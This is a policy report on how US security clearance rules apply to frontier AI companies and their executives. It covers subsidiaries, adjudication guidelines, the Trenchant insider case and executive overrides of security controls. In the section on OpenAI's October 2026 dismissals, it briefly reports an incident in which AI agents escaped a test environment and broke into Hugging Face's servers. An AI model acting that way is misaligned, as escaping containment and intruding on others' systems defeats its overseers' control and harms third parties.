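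A branch office wouldn't help either. A branch can have its own senior management official, such as the site manager, but it is legally part of the same company, and the home office must hold a facility clearance at least as high as the branch's. Corvane's home office would therefore still have the same problem.

If the board does nothing, DCSA can invalidate the facility clearance. The agency writes to Corvane with its reasons, the corrections it requires and a deadline, and informs the government customers. Corvane cannot bid for or win new classified contracts while the invalidation lasts. It can continue existing ones if the customer agrees, and the customer has 15 days to decide. Once Corvane fixes the problem, DCSA restores the clearance.

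If Corvane cannot or will not fix the problem, DCSA moves to revoke its clearance. Even then, the customer may let Corvane finish the contract if it decides that doing so better serves national security. After revocation, Corvane must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. It could regain a clearance later, but only if a sponsor submits a new request.

None of these steps forces the chief executive out. Corvane could keep her, ask DCSA to end the clearance administratively and go back to selling only unclassified services. The pressure to remove her depends on how much classified work is worth to the company. A defence contractor that depends on such work would have almost no choice but to remove her, while a frontier AI company with billions of dollars in commercial revenue might decide to keep its founder and give up a Pentagon contract.

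Under the manual, DCSA also ends a company's clearance, with 30 days' notice, if the company has done no classified work and had no authorised access for 12 months, and has no immediate prospect of a classified contract. If Anthropic's last classified work ended when the Pentagon moved to other suppliers in autumn 2026, the 12 months would end in autumn 2027. A government agency that still wanted the company available could ask DCSA to keep the clearance active, but would have to justify this every year.

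### A separate cleared subsidiary

Corvane's best chance of keeping both its chief executive and its classified work is to create a subsidiary, Corvane Federal, with its own officers and board. If the parent company does not itself need classified information, the manual directs DCSA to have the parent excluded.

The former chief operating officer becomes president and senior management official of Corvane Federal, and the industrial security manager moves with him. DCSA states in its advice on joint ventures that the three required officials must be employees of the organisation that holds the clearance, so they could not do the job while employed only by Corvane. The subsidiary also needs a cleared chair, and Corvane appoints a retired admiral.

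Corvane's board then passes a resolution certifying that the company, its officers and its directors will not need or have access to classified information held by the subsidiary. The resolution also gives Corvane Federal full authority to act "completely independent" of Corvane in carrying out classified contracts and protecting classified information. The subsidiary's board passes its own resolution acknowledging the exclusion. If Corvane had parent companies, DCSA would exclude them too, except any that needed a clearance themselves.

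The table compares what happens to Corvane's leaders under the two arrangements.

| Person | If Corvane itself holds the clearance | If only Corvane Federal holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive whose clearance the government refused | Must leave the post, or lose enough power for the board to exclude her | Excluded with the parent; stays in charge of Corvane |
| Chair and vice-chair | Need clearances | Excluded with the parent |
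| Two foreign directors | Excluded by name | Excluded with the parent |
| Four other American directors | Excluded by name, if DCSA agrees | Excluded with the parent |
| Investor's observer | Perhaps listed and excluded | No role at the subsidiary |
| Industrial security manager | Needs a clearance | Needs a clearance, as an employee of the subsidiary |
| Chief operating officer | Needs a clearance for his work | Needs one as president and senior management official |
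| Chair of Corvane Federal | Post does not exist | Needs a clearance |

With the subsidiary in place, nobody on Corvane's nine-member board needs a clearance unless they also take a post at Corvane Federal. DCSA still gets the parent's organisation chart, list of key managers and certificate of foreign interests, so it can assess foreign ownership all the way up the corporate chain. But it no longer investigates the people on that list, even the chair.

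Corvane should pass its exclusion resolution before it gives up its existing clearance. When a parent's clearance ends, DCSA will invalidate and eventually terminate the subsidiary's clearance too, unless the parent has been excluded.

The subsidiary should also be a corporation. Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible, but their managers almost always need clearances, because DCSA rarely finds that a manager has little enough authority to be excluded. DCSA also warns that if an LLC's owner manages it directly, establishing whether the company qualifies for a clearance can be extremely hard. OpenAI Public Sector is an LLC, so if it holds a clearance, the government has probably investigated its managers.

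A subsidiary works well for delivering a finished model to a classified network and supporting its users there. It works less well if the customer wants the model trained on classified data. Corvane's researchers couldn't do that training as Corvane employees, because Corvane would have no clearance. They would have to join Corvane Federal, which would take some of the most valuable staff out of the main laboratory. Otherwise Corvane itself would need a clearance, and DCSA would again ask about the chief executive.

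The subsidiary's independence also has practical limits. Corvane owns its shares and can replace its directors. It supplies the subsidiary's money, its models and every model update. The resolution restrains Corvane only in matters connected with classified contracts. If the president of Corvane Federal wanted a more secure version of the model, they would have to ask Corvane's chief executive to build one.

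### What an excluded leader still controls

Under either arrangement, Corvane's excluded leaders keep almost all their authority over the company's most valuable property. The chief executive who stays in charge of the parent still decides who can copy the weights and which data centres hold them. Because the weights and the security plans are mostly unclassified, excluding her from classified information does not keep her away from them, and nobody has to certify that she could not do harm with that access.

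The programme does not cover even the government's own sensitive but unclassified information, known as controlled unclassified information, which contractors must protect under separate rules. DCSA may check on it during inspections, but only when a classified contract covers it and the agency has told the contractor how it will judge compliance. A company's commercial model weights are even further outside the programme's scope.

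DCSA could argue that the second statement in an exclusion resolution already covers some of this. If the military runs Corvane's model on a classified network, anyone who controls how Corvane trains the model can affect the classified work. If a chief executive tolerated poor security, an intruder might tamper with the training data, and the resulting fault would carry over to the classified copy. On this reading, no frontier developer could honestly exclude its chief executive while its models were in classified use, even if it worked through a subsidiary.

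The argument is reasonable, but it could also be made about any company whose commercial software runs on classified systems, and the government does not clear all of those companies' chief executives. The resolution also refers to policies and practices in performing classified contracts, which most naturally means how the contractor handles classified work. DCSA would have to deliberately change its approach to treat making the product as part of that.

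If a company trains a model further on classified data, the resulting weights would probably be classified, and the company would have to protect that copy under Part 117 and keep it from excluded leaders. The original weights would remain in the commercial data centres under the chief executive's control, and a thief could use them to build something nearly as capable.

Corvane could not obtain clearances for its excluded directors by volunteering them. RAND, a research organisation, explains in its account of federal vetting that an applicant must need classified information for official duties. The exclusion resolution is a formal statement that the director has no such need.

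DCSA has more options than the company because it can refuse an exclusion. If a frontier developer does classified work in its own name, the agency could, without any new law, refuse to exclude directors who are US citizens and investigate all of them. At Corvane this would add four people to the five already cleared. The two foreign directors would still be ineligible, so DCSA would have to keep excluding them or make their departure a condition of the clearance. If Corvane responded by moving its classified work to Corvane Federal, DCSA could not ask anything of the parent's directors until it had decided whether the parent also needed a clearance.

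## How clearance criteria fit globally connected technology executives

In the Corvane example, officials refused the new chief executive a clearance because of her family's business abroad. Real officials would decide her case under the thirteen guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, usually called Directive 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. The guidelines have applied across the federal government since June 2017, and they are the same for an AI founder as for any other applicant.

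### The whole-person judgment

Each guideline in Directive 4 describes a concern, the facts that may disqualify someone and the facts that may ease the concern. Officials weigh how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed, and whether it leaves them open to pressure. They then make an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person rather than calculating a score. A serious problem under one guideline, or a pattern of smaller ones, can be enough for a refusal.

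Officials can grant a clearance only if they find it "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and doubt counts against the applicant. They could therefore deny an executive a clearance solely because the executive's foreign dealings are too complicated to understand.

Adjudicators can also clear someone who falls short of the criteria. They may attach conditions, such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements, or grant a waiver when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concerns. The directive does not favour executives, but a founder whose company the military depends on has a much better case for a waiver than an engineer the company could replace.

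Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the department must normally give reasons to a contractor's employee who faces refusal, offer a hearing where the employee can have a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and explain how to appeal. But the case usually stops if the employee no longer needs access and no hearing has begun. If Corvane moved its chief executive back to research while her case was open, she might never get a decision that cleared her name.

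### Foreign relatives, ministers and second passports

Under the foreign influence criterion, officials look for ties that divide a person's allegiance or give someone abroad a hold over them, such as relatives, friends, business associates, property or shares. They also consider which country is involved, especially whether its government is known to target Americans for sensitive information.

Suppose Corvane's chief executive owns a fifth of her parents' construction company in another country, a stake worth $4 million, and holds $2 billion of Corvane shares. Officials may discount a foreign interest that is too small or routine to influence its owner, and this one is worth only 0.2 per cent as much as her Corvane shares. But her parents still live in that country and depend on government building contracts, which could expose her to pressure however small her stake is. Her long-standing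 ties to the United States would probably resolve the concern in her favour if the country were Norway, but they might not if it were one whose intelligence service recruited inside American technology companies.

Her meetings with ministers are harder to excuse. US officials can disregard contacts that are casual and infrequent, but she meets foreign officials every week. US officials can also disregard contacts that are on US government business or approved by an agency head, but a sales trip for Corvane is neither. She would have to persuade them that she is unlikely ever to have to choose between the minister's interests and those of the United States. That is difficult if the minister is offering money and electricity for a data centre and wants Corvane's newest model kept there.

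The foreign preference criterion covers people who act as if they favour another country. Before 2017, using the rights of a foreign citizenship, for instance by holding a current foreign passport, could count against an applicant. Now a second citizenship is not disqualifying without an objective sign that it conflicts with US interests or that the applicant tried to hide it. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for people with clearances, called this the only major change after eight years of review.

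This helps the many founders born abroad, because officials can excuse a citizenship that comes only from birth or parents. It helps less with a citizenship acquired later, because applying for one is still a listed concern. An American executive would have to explain accepting a passport from a country seeking the company's investment, hiding a foreign passport from security officials, or using one to enter the United States.

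Under the separate heading of outside activities, paid or unpaid service for a foreign government, company or individual can raise a concern. So can work with any organisation, even an American one, that analyses or publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Technology leaders routinely do such work as members of ministers' advisory councils, trustees of think tanks and speakers at policy institutes. The concern can be resolved if a security office reviews the activity and finds no conflict, or if the person gives it up when told of one. Even an ordinary appointment to a foreign council becomes a serious problem if the executive accepts it without asking and doesn't disclose it.

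### Candour, money and drugs

Many of the concerns above depend on whether the person disclosed something. This is explicit under the heading of personal conduct, where refusing to cooperate with an investigation or to answer truthfully is normally enough by itself for officials to deny clearance. Deliberately leaving something off the questionnaire can also be enough, though officials can forgive someone who corrects the omission promptly, before anyone confronts them.

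The federal questionnaire covers contact with foreign governments over the previous seven years. A machinist may have nothing to list, while Corvane's chief executive may have met several hundred officials over dozens of trips. She will forget some, and a clearance official who finds twenty names missing has to decide whether she forgot them, which isn't falsification, or left them out deliberately. Her best protection is an assistant who keeps a complete diary.

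Officials can also consider whether an executive has released proprietary information, broken a client's confidence or violated a written commitment to an employer. Technology companies often accuse departing staff of these things, so a founder's old lawsuits may receive more attention than expected.

The financial criteria deal mainly with debt and unexplained wealth. Unpaid bills, tax offences, gambling and spending beyond one's means suggest poor self-control or a need for money. Sudden wealth may mean that someone is paying the person. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary, and colleagues accepted his story that the money came from his wife's family.

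A rich founder easily passes the financial criterion, because a legal source of income answers the concern about affluence. But the criterion is nearly useless for detecting a bribe, since a secret payment of $500,000 that would stand out in Aldrich Ames's bank account would be hard to notice among a billionaire's share sales, loans and venture investments. The criterion also doesn't cover financial pressure on the company itself, such as a need for $20 billion from a foreign state fund. Officials would have to deal with that under the foreign influence criterion or through the separate review of foreign ownership.

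The questions about drug use may surprise more technology executives than anything else on the form. The concern covers federally controlled substances, including marijuana in states that allow it, and misuse of other drugs. Taking a prescribed drug as the doctor intended is not misuse. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 statute, bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses drugs unlawfully, and agencies cannot waive it. Officials can excuse past use if it was rare or long ago, or if the person has stopped. Applicants can support a claim to have stopped by signing a promise to abstain, with any further use as grounds for revocation. Using drugs while cleared is listed as a separate concern.

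The clearance criterion closest to the security of model weights is "handling protected information", which founders rarely think about. Under it, officials may consider carelessness with a company's proprietary information as well as with classified documents. They may also count lax security practices that continue "despite counseling by management". A chief executive has no manager, so the counselling would have to come from the board, and boards seldom record warnings to a founder about things like using an insecure phone.

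### What a cleared chief executive must report

Once cleared, people must report life changes that could affect their eligibility, under the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (Directive 3). The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) extended these duties to cleared contractor staff from February 2021.

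All cleared people must report foreign travel, contact with a suspected intelligence service and close personal ties to foreigners. Those eligible for Top Secret information must also report foreign bank accounts, property and business involvement, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. The table applies the rules to an invented month for Corvane's chief executive, supposing she had received her Top Secret clearance after all.

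| Event | Does she have to report it? |
|---|---|
| She flies to Abu Dhabi to discuss a data centre with a minister | Yes, beforehand, with her itinerary and planned contacts |
| The same minister visits her in San Francisco | Usually not, unless she suspects a link to an intelligence service |
| She and the minister become close friends | Yes |
| She opens a bank account in London and buys a flat in Lisbon | Yes, both |
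| She joins the board of a foreign company | Yes |
| She sells $20 million of Corvane shares | Probably, as an unusual gain |
| A foreign state fund invests in Corvane | Not as a personal matter; Corvane declares its foreign ties separately |

The first two rows describe nearly the same conversation. *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a training presentation for cleared contractors by Exum and McEllen, explains how DCSA applies the rules. Travel counts as official only if it directly supports a US government contract, so almost every business trip an AI executive makes is "unofficial" and reportable. A meeting in the US is reportable only if the relationship involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation, or if the executive repeatedly shares private information that the public couldn't find. Ordinary professional conversation doesn't count, so she could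 discuss a $10 billion investment with a minister every week in her own office, or by phone, without filing a contact report.

Directive 3 requires approval before unofficial travel, but for Pentagon contractors this is mostly paperwork, even for someone who is abroad half the month. A trip counts as approved once the traveller has given notice and an itinerary, and the company has reported the trip and passed on official travel advice. For countries named in the annual US threat assessment, the company must also have arranged a briefing with DCSA. A company can group a frequent traveller's reports over periods of up to 120 days. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* explains that the agency made reporting easier because the rule covers more than a million cleared employees at about 12,000 facilities. Contractors who use DCSA's bulk-upload tool must send in trips at least every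 30 days.

She files her reports with her own company's facility security officer, who at Corvane is the industrial security manager, several levels below her. He must also report adverse information about her if it is more than rumour. Directive 3 lists what cleared colleagues should report about each other, including unexplained wealth, drug misuse and an unwillingness to follow security rules. If she won't hand over her itineraries, he has to tell the government, even though she controls his pay. Some security officers would do that, but a system that depends on it will work worse for chief executives than for anyone else in the company.

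Continuous vetting should fill some of these gaps. The government runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records while a person holds a clearance, instead of waiting years for the next full investigation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes self-reporting as an important part of this process for its own clearance holders. The automated checks would pick up an arrest in California or a federal tax lien, but they would reveal little about a verbal promise made at a dinner in Abu Dhabi.

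### Elon Musk's clearance and the questions about Sam Altman

The best public example of these rules applied to a technology founder is Elon Musk, who leads the rocket company SpaceX, a large military contractor, and the AI developer xAI. In February 2025 Musk wrote, "I've had a top secret clearance for many years". The October 2025 court opinion in *New York Times Company v. United States Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency*, reproduced by FindLaw, collects this and his other public statements. In 2022 he wrote that he had spoken to Vladimir Putin once, about 18 months earlier. In 2023 he said he occasionally took ketamine on prescription. In 2024 he wrote that after smoking marijuana on a video podcast he had agreed to NASA's request for three years of random drug tests.

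Each statement falls under a heading in Directive 4, but none is enough on its own to decide a case. A single call with a foreign president may be harmless, and prescribed ketamine is a concern only if the patient misuses it. The marijuana use is a clearer problem if he held a clearance at the time, and officials can attach safeguards such as random testing to a clearance.

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Musk and SpaceX had repeatedly failed to meet federal reporting rules, including by withholding some details of his meetings with foreign leaders. The report relied on internal documents and people with knowledge of the company. The Deccan Herald, which carried the story, lists at least three federal reviews, by the Pentagon's inspector general, the Air Force and the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security. The Air Force had also refused Musk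 a higher level of access, citing possible security risks. According to Hammer's (2024) summary of the Times report for Semafor, at least nine foreign countries had raised concerns about him with US officials.

A review does not establish that Musk broke the rules, and refusing someone extra access does not cancel a Top Secret clearance. If the access was to a special access programme, which has tighter controls than ordinary Top Secret work, the Pentagon's hearing rules would not have covered the refusal. In May 2025 the House Oversight Democrats (2025), who opposed Musk's role in the Trump administration, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for any files on Musk under the headings of foreign influence and foreign preference.

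In September 2024 the Times had asked DCSA only for a list of Musk's clearances. The agency found a two-page document and withheld it to protect his privacy. The newspaper sued, and on 8 October 2025 Judge Denise Cote ruled in its favour. She reasoned that Musk had given up much of his privacy by discussing the subject himself, and that the public had an interest in how thoroughly the agency vets the head of a major contractor. The agency had argued that even a redacted document would show whether the clearance came with conditions or a waiver. Cote replied that revealing a condition would hardly embarrass someone who had already discussed his drug tests in public.

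Cote later narrowed the newspaper's victory. She let the government leave out the first of the two pages after it said that they came from separate systems and that only the second held the list. On 2 March 2026 she also let it black out two entries on national security grounds, according to the Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026). Her rulings do not show whether Musk's clearance has conditions, so outsiders cannot use the case to judge how officials weighed a founder's foreign contacts. If a clearance is meant to reassure the public about a powerful executive, people have to rely almost entirely on trust in the officials who granted it.

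Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attracted similar questions. The podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers national security concerns about his dealings in the Gulf, which Farrow and Marantz had reported in the New Yorker. Officials would examine contacts such as Gulf investors and ministers under the foreign influence criterion. However, concerns that journalists raise are not equivalent to a clearance decision.

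### Leaders who are not US citizens

This weighing does not take place for a foreign company leader, because only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. Under the Defense Department's 1992 directive, a non-citizen immigrant who needs classified information for a private-sector job can seek at most a "limited access authorization", which is narrower than a clearance.

Some of the most important people in AI therefore fall outside the American clearance system. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and became its head, is British and has long worked in London. Mustafa Suleyman, another British co-founder, went to Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Their companies can still do classified work through cleared Americans elsewhere in the corporate group. Britain can vet its own citizens, but a British clearance doesn't make someone eligible to be the senior management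 official of an American contractor.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could apply a nationality test to AI companies without a classified contract. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign-person employees. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

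The June order did not exclude the same people as a clearance requirement would, because a green card holder does not normally count as a foreign person under US export rules. Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, was a green card holder, according to his lawyers. A clearance requirement would have excluded him, but an order like the one in June would not have.

The restriction applied to foreign persons of any rank, but it would have affected those who build and test models far more than those who run the company. An engineer cannot work without access to the model, but a foreign director without access can still attend the board meeting, hear the release plans and vote on the security budget. The same restriction would do more harm to a laboratory whose leaders are abroad. If the Commerce Department sent Google the same order about a DeepMind model, Hassabis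 and most of his London colleagues could lose access to a model they had made.

Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct. It cites a military export rule that has companies screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. This is fairer to foreign engineers, who make up much of the field. By one 2023 estimate, about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. A Canadian researcher who goes home at Christmas would pass easily. The approach would be harder on executives, because an American chief executive who flies to a listed country every month to raise money would have all three warning signs.

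### How well vetting predicts betrayal

Clearance refusal rates are a poor measure of whether vetting works. In the 2010s, US intelligence officials reported rates to Congress that ranged from under one per cent at some agencies to several per cent at others. A low rate could mean that the checks are lax, or that companies don't put forward people they expect to fail and people with something to hide don't apply. Nobody can observe what the refused applicants would have done with access, and officials refuse many of them over debts or drugs rather than suspected spying.

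Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre examined 173 Americans who had spied between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, 37 per cent had no clearance, which means most of the others had passed an investigation. Two-thirds had volunteered to spy, and about 80 per cent had received no payment. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive, and foreign ties had become more common among the offenders.

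For executives, this evidence supports the attention officials pay to foreign ties and weakens the case for concentrating on debt. But a study of spies includes only those who were caught and leaves out people whom vetting deterred or excluded. It also provides very little information about company leaders, since most of the offenders were soldiers, officials and ordinary contractor staff.

Prediction is harder still because spies are rare. If 50 of the million cleared contractor employees were spying, a check that caught 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged one per cent of honest people would flag 40 spies and about 10,000 honest employees. Only about one flagged person in 250 would be guilty. Real officials know more about each person than this example assumes, but they face the same problem.

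The usual warning signs also hardly distinguish disloyal founders from loyal ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of spies have substantial foreign business ties and only 20 per cent of ordinary applicants do. Finding such ties then multiplies the odds that an applicant is a spy by four. If 95 per cent of disloyal AI founders and 90 per cent of loyal ones have them, finding them barely changes the odds. Officials who apply this criterion strictly would refuse nearly every founder, and those who apply it loosely would learn almost nothing from it.

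Investigators would have to look for things that ordinary international business doesn't explain, such as a hidden shareholding, a relative's sudden job with a state company or a meeting that a founder left out of the itinerary. Some of these would turn up only in intelligence files. A careful interviewer with those files and a complete diary of foreign meetings has a reasonable chance of noticing that something is missing.

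## Executives who can override security controls

Even a careful background check covers only what a person has already done. Once in the job, a chief executive can weaken a company's security without breaking any rules, because chief executives usually have the authority to change them.

Suppose Corvane's security team wants three weeks to inspect a partner's data centre before the company copies its newest model there. The chief executive has promised a launch in ten days, so she grants an exception. She may be right to, since every company makes exceptions. But a copy of the weights is now protected by defences that nobody at Corvane has tested, and the next manager who wants an exception will cite her decision.

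An executive can weaken security gradually by cutting its budget. A security team that loses a third of its staff will still answer urgent calls, but it will drop less visible work, such as removing the access rights of people who have changed jobs. The executive can also dismiss anyone who objects, which will probably make colleagues less willing to object. If something goes missing, the executive may choose the investigator, see the findings first and decide what to tell the authorities.

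An engineer who wants to steal a model has to get past the security controls, but an executive can ask someone to relax them and give a business reason. To an observer, that exception looks the same as one requested by a loyal executive.

### The security officer works for the chief executive

The NISPOM binds only companies with classified work. Even there, the chief executive usually appoints the facility security officer and the insider threat official, the two people best placed to notice that the chief executive is behaving oddly. The chief executive makes these appointments as senior management official under 32 CFR 117.7. The company has to report a replacement, but nothing in that section requires the government's consent beforehand.

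The rule is stricter about exceptions. Before departing from a requirement, a cleared company must explain in writing why it can't comply, propose alternative measures, say how long the exception should last and get the agency's approval. DCSA can inspect without notice, and the company must arrange private interviews with employees when federal investigators ask for them. The company must also tell its staff about the hotlines agencies run for reporting security problems.

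Because Part 117 covers classified documents but not a commercial model's weights, an executive could relax the weights' protection openly in a meeting but would have to mishandle the documents in secret.

### The Trenchant case

Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. The tools exploit software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for the business since at least 2016, had been stealing its tools for two and a half years when he became its general manager in October 2024.

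Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. He admitted taking eight components and selling them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He signed contracts that paid him for the tools and for later technical support. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington, in a release with the same title, valued the contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. The Justice Department did not name the broker, but the Treasury identified it as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on the day Williams was sentenced, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

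In the month Williams was promoted, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its tools. The company started an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the investigator. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes these events, citing the statement of facts that accompanied his guilty plea. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant reported these findings to the FBI in November 2024.

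In February 2025 Williams suspended a Trenchant developer on a video call, and the company later fired the man. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of leaking tools for hacking the Chrome browser. He denies it and told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The court documents do not cover whether Williams steered suspicion towards him.

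Williams sold the last component for $500,000 in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He told them the thief was most likely an insider who had copied the code from the secure network onto a portable device, which was how he had stolen it himself. In August agents confronted him with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He had to forfeit $1.3 million, his house and his luxury goods, and pay $1.3 million in restitution. The court later added $10 million, while prosecutors had wanted $35 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison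 for selling zero-day exploits*.

Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, on a team that checked equipment for classified networks. Australian officials must have vetted him for that job, and evidently found nothing that ruled him out. There may have been nothing to find, since his known crimes began in April 2022, at least five years after he left the agency. The agency would not say whether he still held a clearance when he was caught, according to Greene's *Peter Williams*.

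Williams's vetting status in the United States is less clear. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Justice Department called his employer a "cleared defense contractor". But as a non-citizen on a work visa, he could hardly have been its senior management official, so the US government had probably vetted someone other than the person who ran the business day to day.

Repeated checks might not have caught him. His expensive holidays and $1.5 million house were conspicuous, but he earned more than $775,000 in 2024, and plenty of people on that salary spend similarly. He also moved the cryptocurrency through several accounts before it reached his bank. Checks on his wellbeing might have worked better. His family told the court about years of depression, burnout and money worries, which a good interviewer could have drawn out. The FBI solved the case from outside the company, after the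 stolen code turned up in a broker's hands.

Williams's lawyer said in his defence that the tools were commercial products and were not classified. That may be the most useful fact for AI companies, because most model weights are also unclassified commercial products. The comparison is limited because Williams had "super user" access to the secure network and could see its activity logs, which few chief executives can do. He stole the tools as an ordinary insider would, and used his rank afterwards, when he supervised the people looking for the thief.

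A company can prevent that with a simple rule barring anyone who could have taken the missing material from supervising the search for it. At Trenchant, that would have meant handing the inquiry to L3Harris or to an outside firm as soon as the first tool surfaced.

### OpenAI's security warnings

Executives more often override security by choosing speed, which doesn't require dishonesty. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by AsiaOne, that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

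Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. The store's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Staff also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

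OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protecting itself. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The company said it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps the most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It also said the shared store does not contain model weights.

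Both accounts could be true, because the staff were talking mostly about research secrets and OpenAI's answer is most convincing about model weights. Former employees who lost an argument are not neutral witnesses, and Reuters did not name most of its sources. Still, OpenAI would probably not have moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August if it had thought the problem was small.

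None of these people accused a leader of disloyalty, so vetting would not have helped. The directors also received the warnings, which suggests that telling the board is not enough.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

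OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

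The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given the access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say that rules were still being written during the Hugging Face investigation, and that their dismissal has frightened colleagues who now can't tell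 what is allowed.

Outsiders can't tell whether the three dismissals were justified. Companies that protect secrets have to enforce their rules, and OpenAI's critics have mostly complained that it was too lax. If the three did share material they should not have, dismissing them was ordinary security. But the management that wrote the rules also investigated the breach, chose the penalty and kept the evidence. An executive who wanted to remove an inconvenient researcher could use the same procedure and issue the same statement. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

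### Controls that bind the people at the top

Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would work best against a thief like Williams, who would have needed an accomplice or a colleague he could fool. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to weights, and OpenAI had described a similar control in 2024. Neither company said whether its chief executive could suspend the requirement. To bind an executive, the control needs a second approver who answers to somebody else, because a subordinate may be afraid to refuse. Changing the approval system must also take two people, so that no administrator can switch it off alone.

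A head of security who reports to the board is harder to silence, provided the directors also control that person's pay and dismissal. US law has similarly protected outside auditors since 2002 by requiring the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to hire them. There is no equivalent requirement for security, and no frontier developer appears to have published a rule requiring board approval to dismiss its head of security.

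Reporting to directors helps little if the directors can't stand up to the founder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors revolted, and he returned within days.

Among frontier AI companies, OpenAI has published the most about a board committee that oversees security. When it created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member. That September, the company removed him from the committee, made Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter its chair, and gave it the power to delay a model's release. As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta must describe each year how their boards oversee cybersecurity. Part-time directors get most of what they know from management, so a board committee needs its own budget for outside investigators and private meetings with security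 staff without executives present.

Companies can log every exception with little effort or expense, and the NISPOM's waiver procedure is a good model. A log fails if nobody independent reads it, or if executives grant exceptions by phone without recording them. Publishing a current list would show thieves where controls have been relaxed, so a board committee or a government inspector has to read the log instead. Frontier developers do not seem to have said publicly whether they keep such a log for executives.

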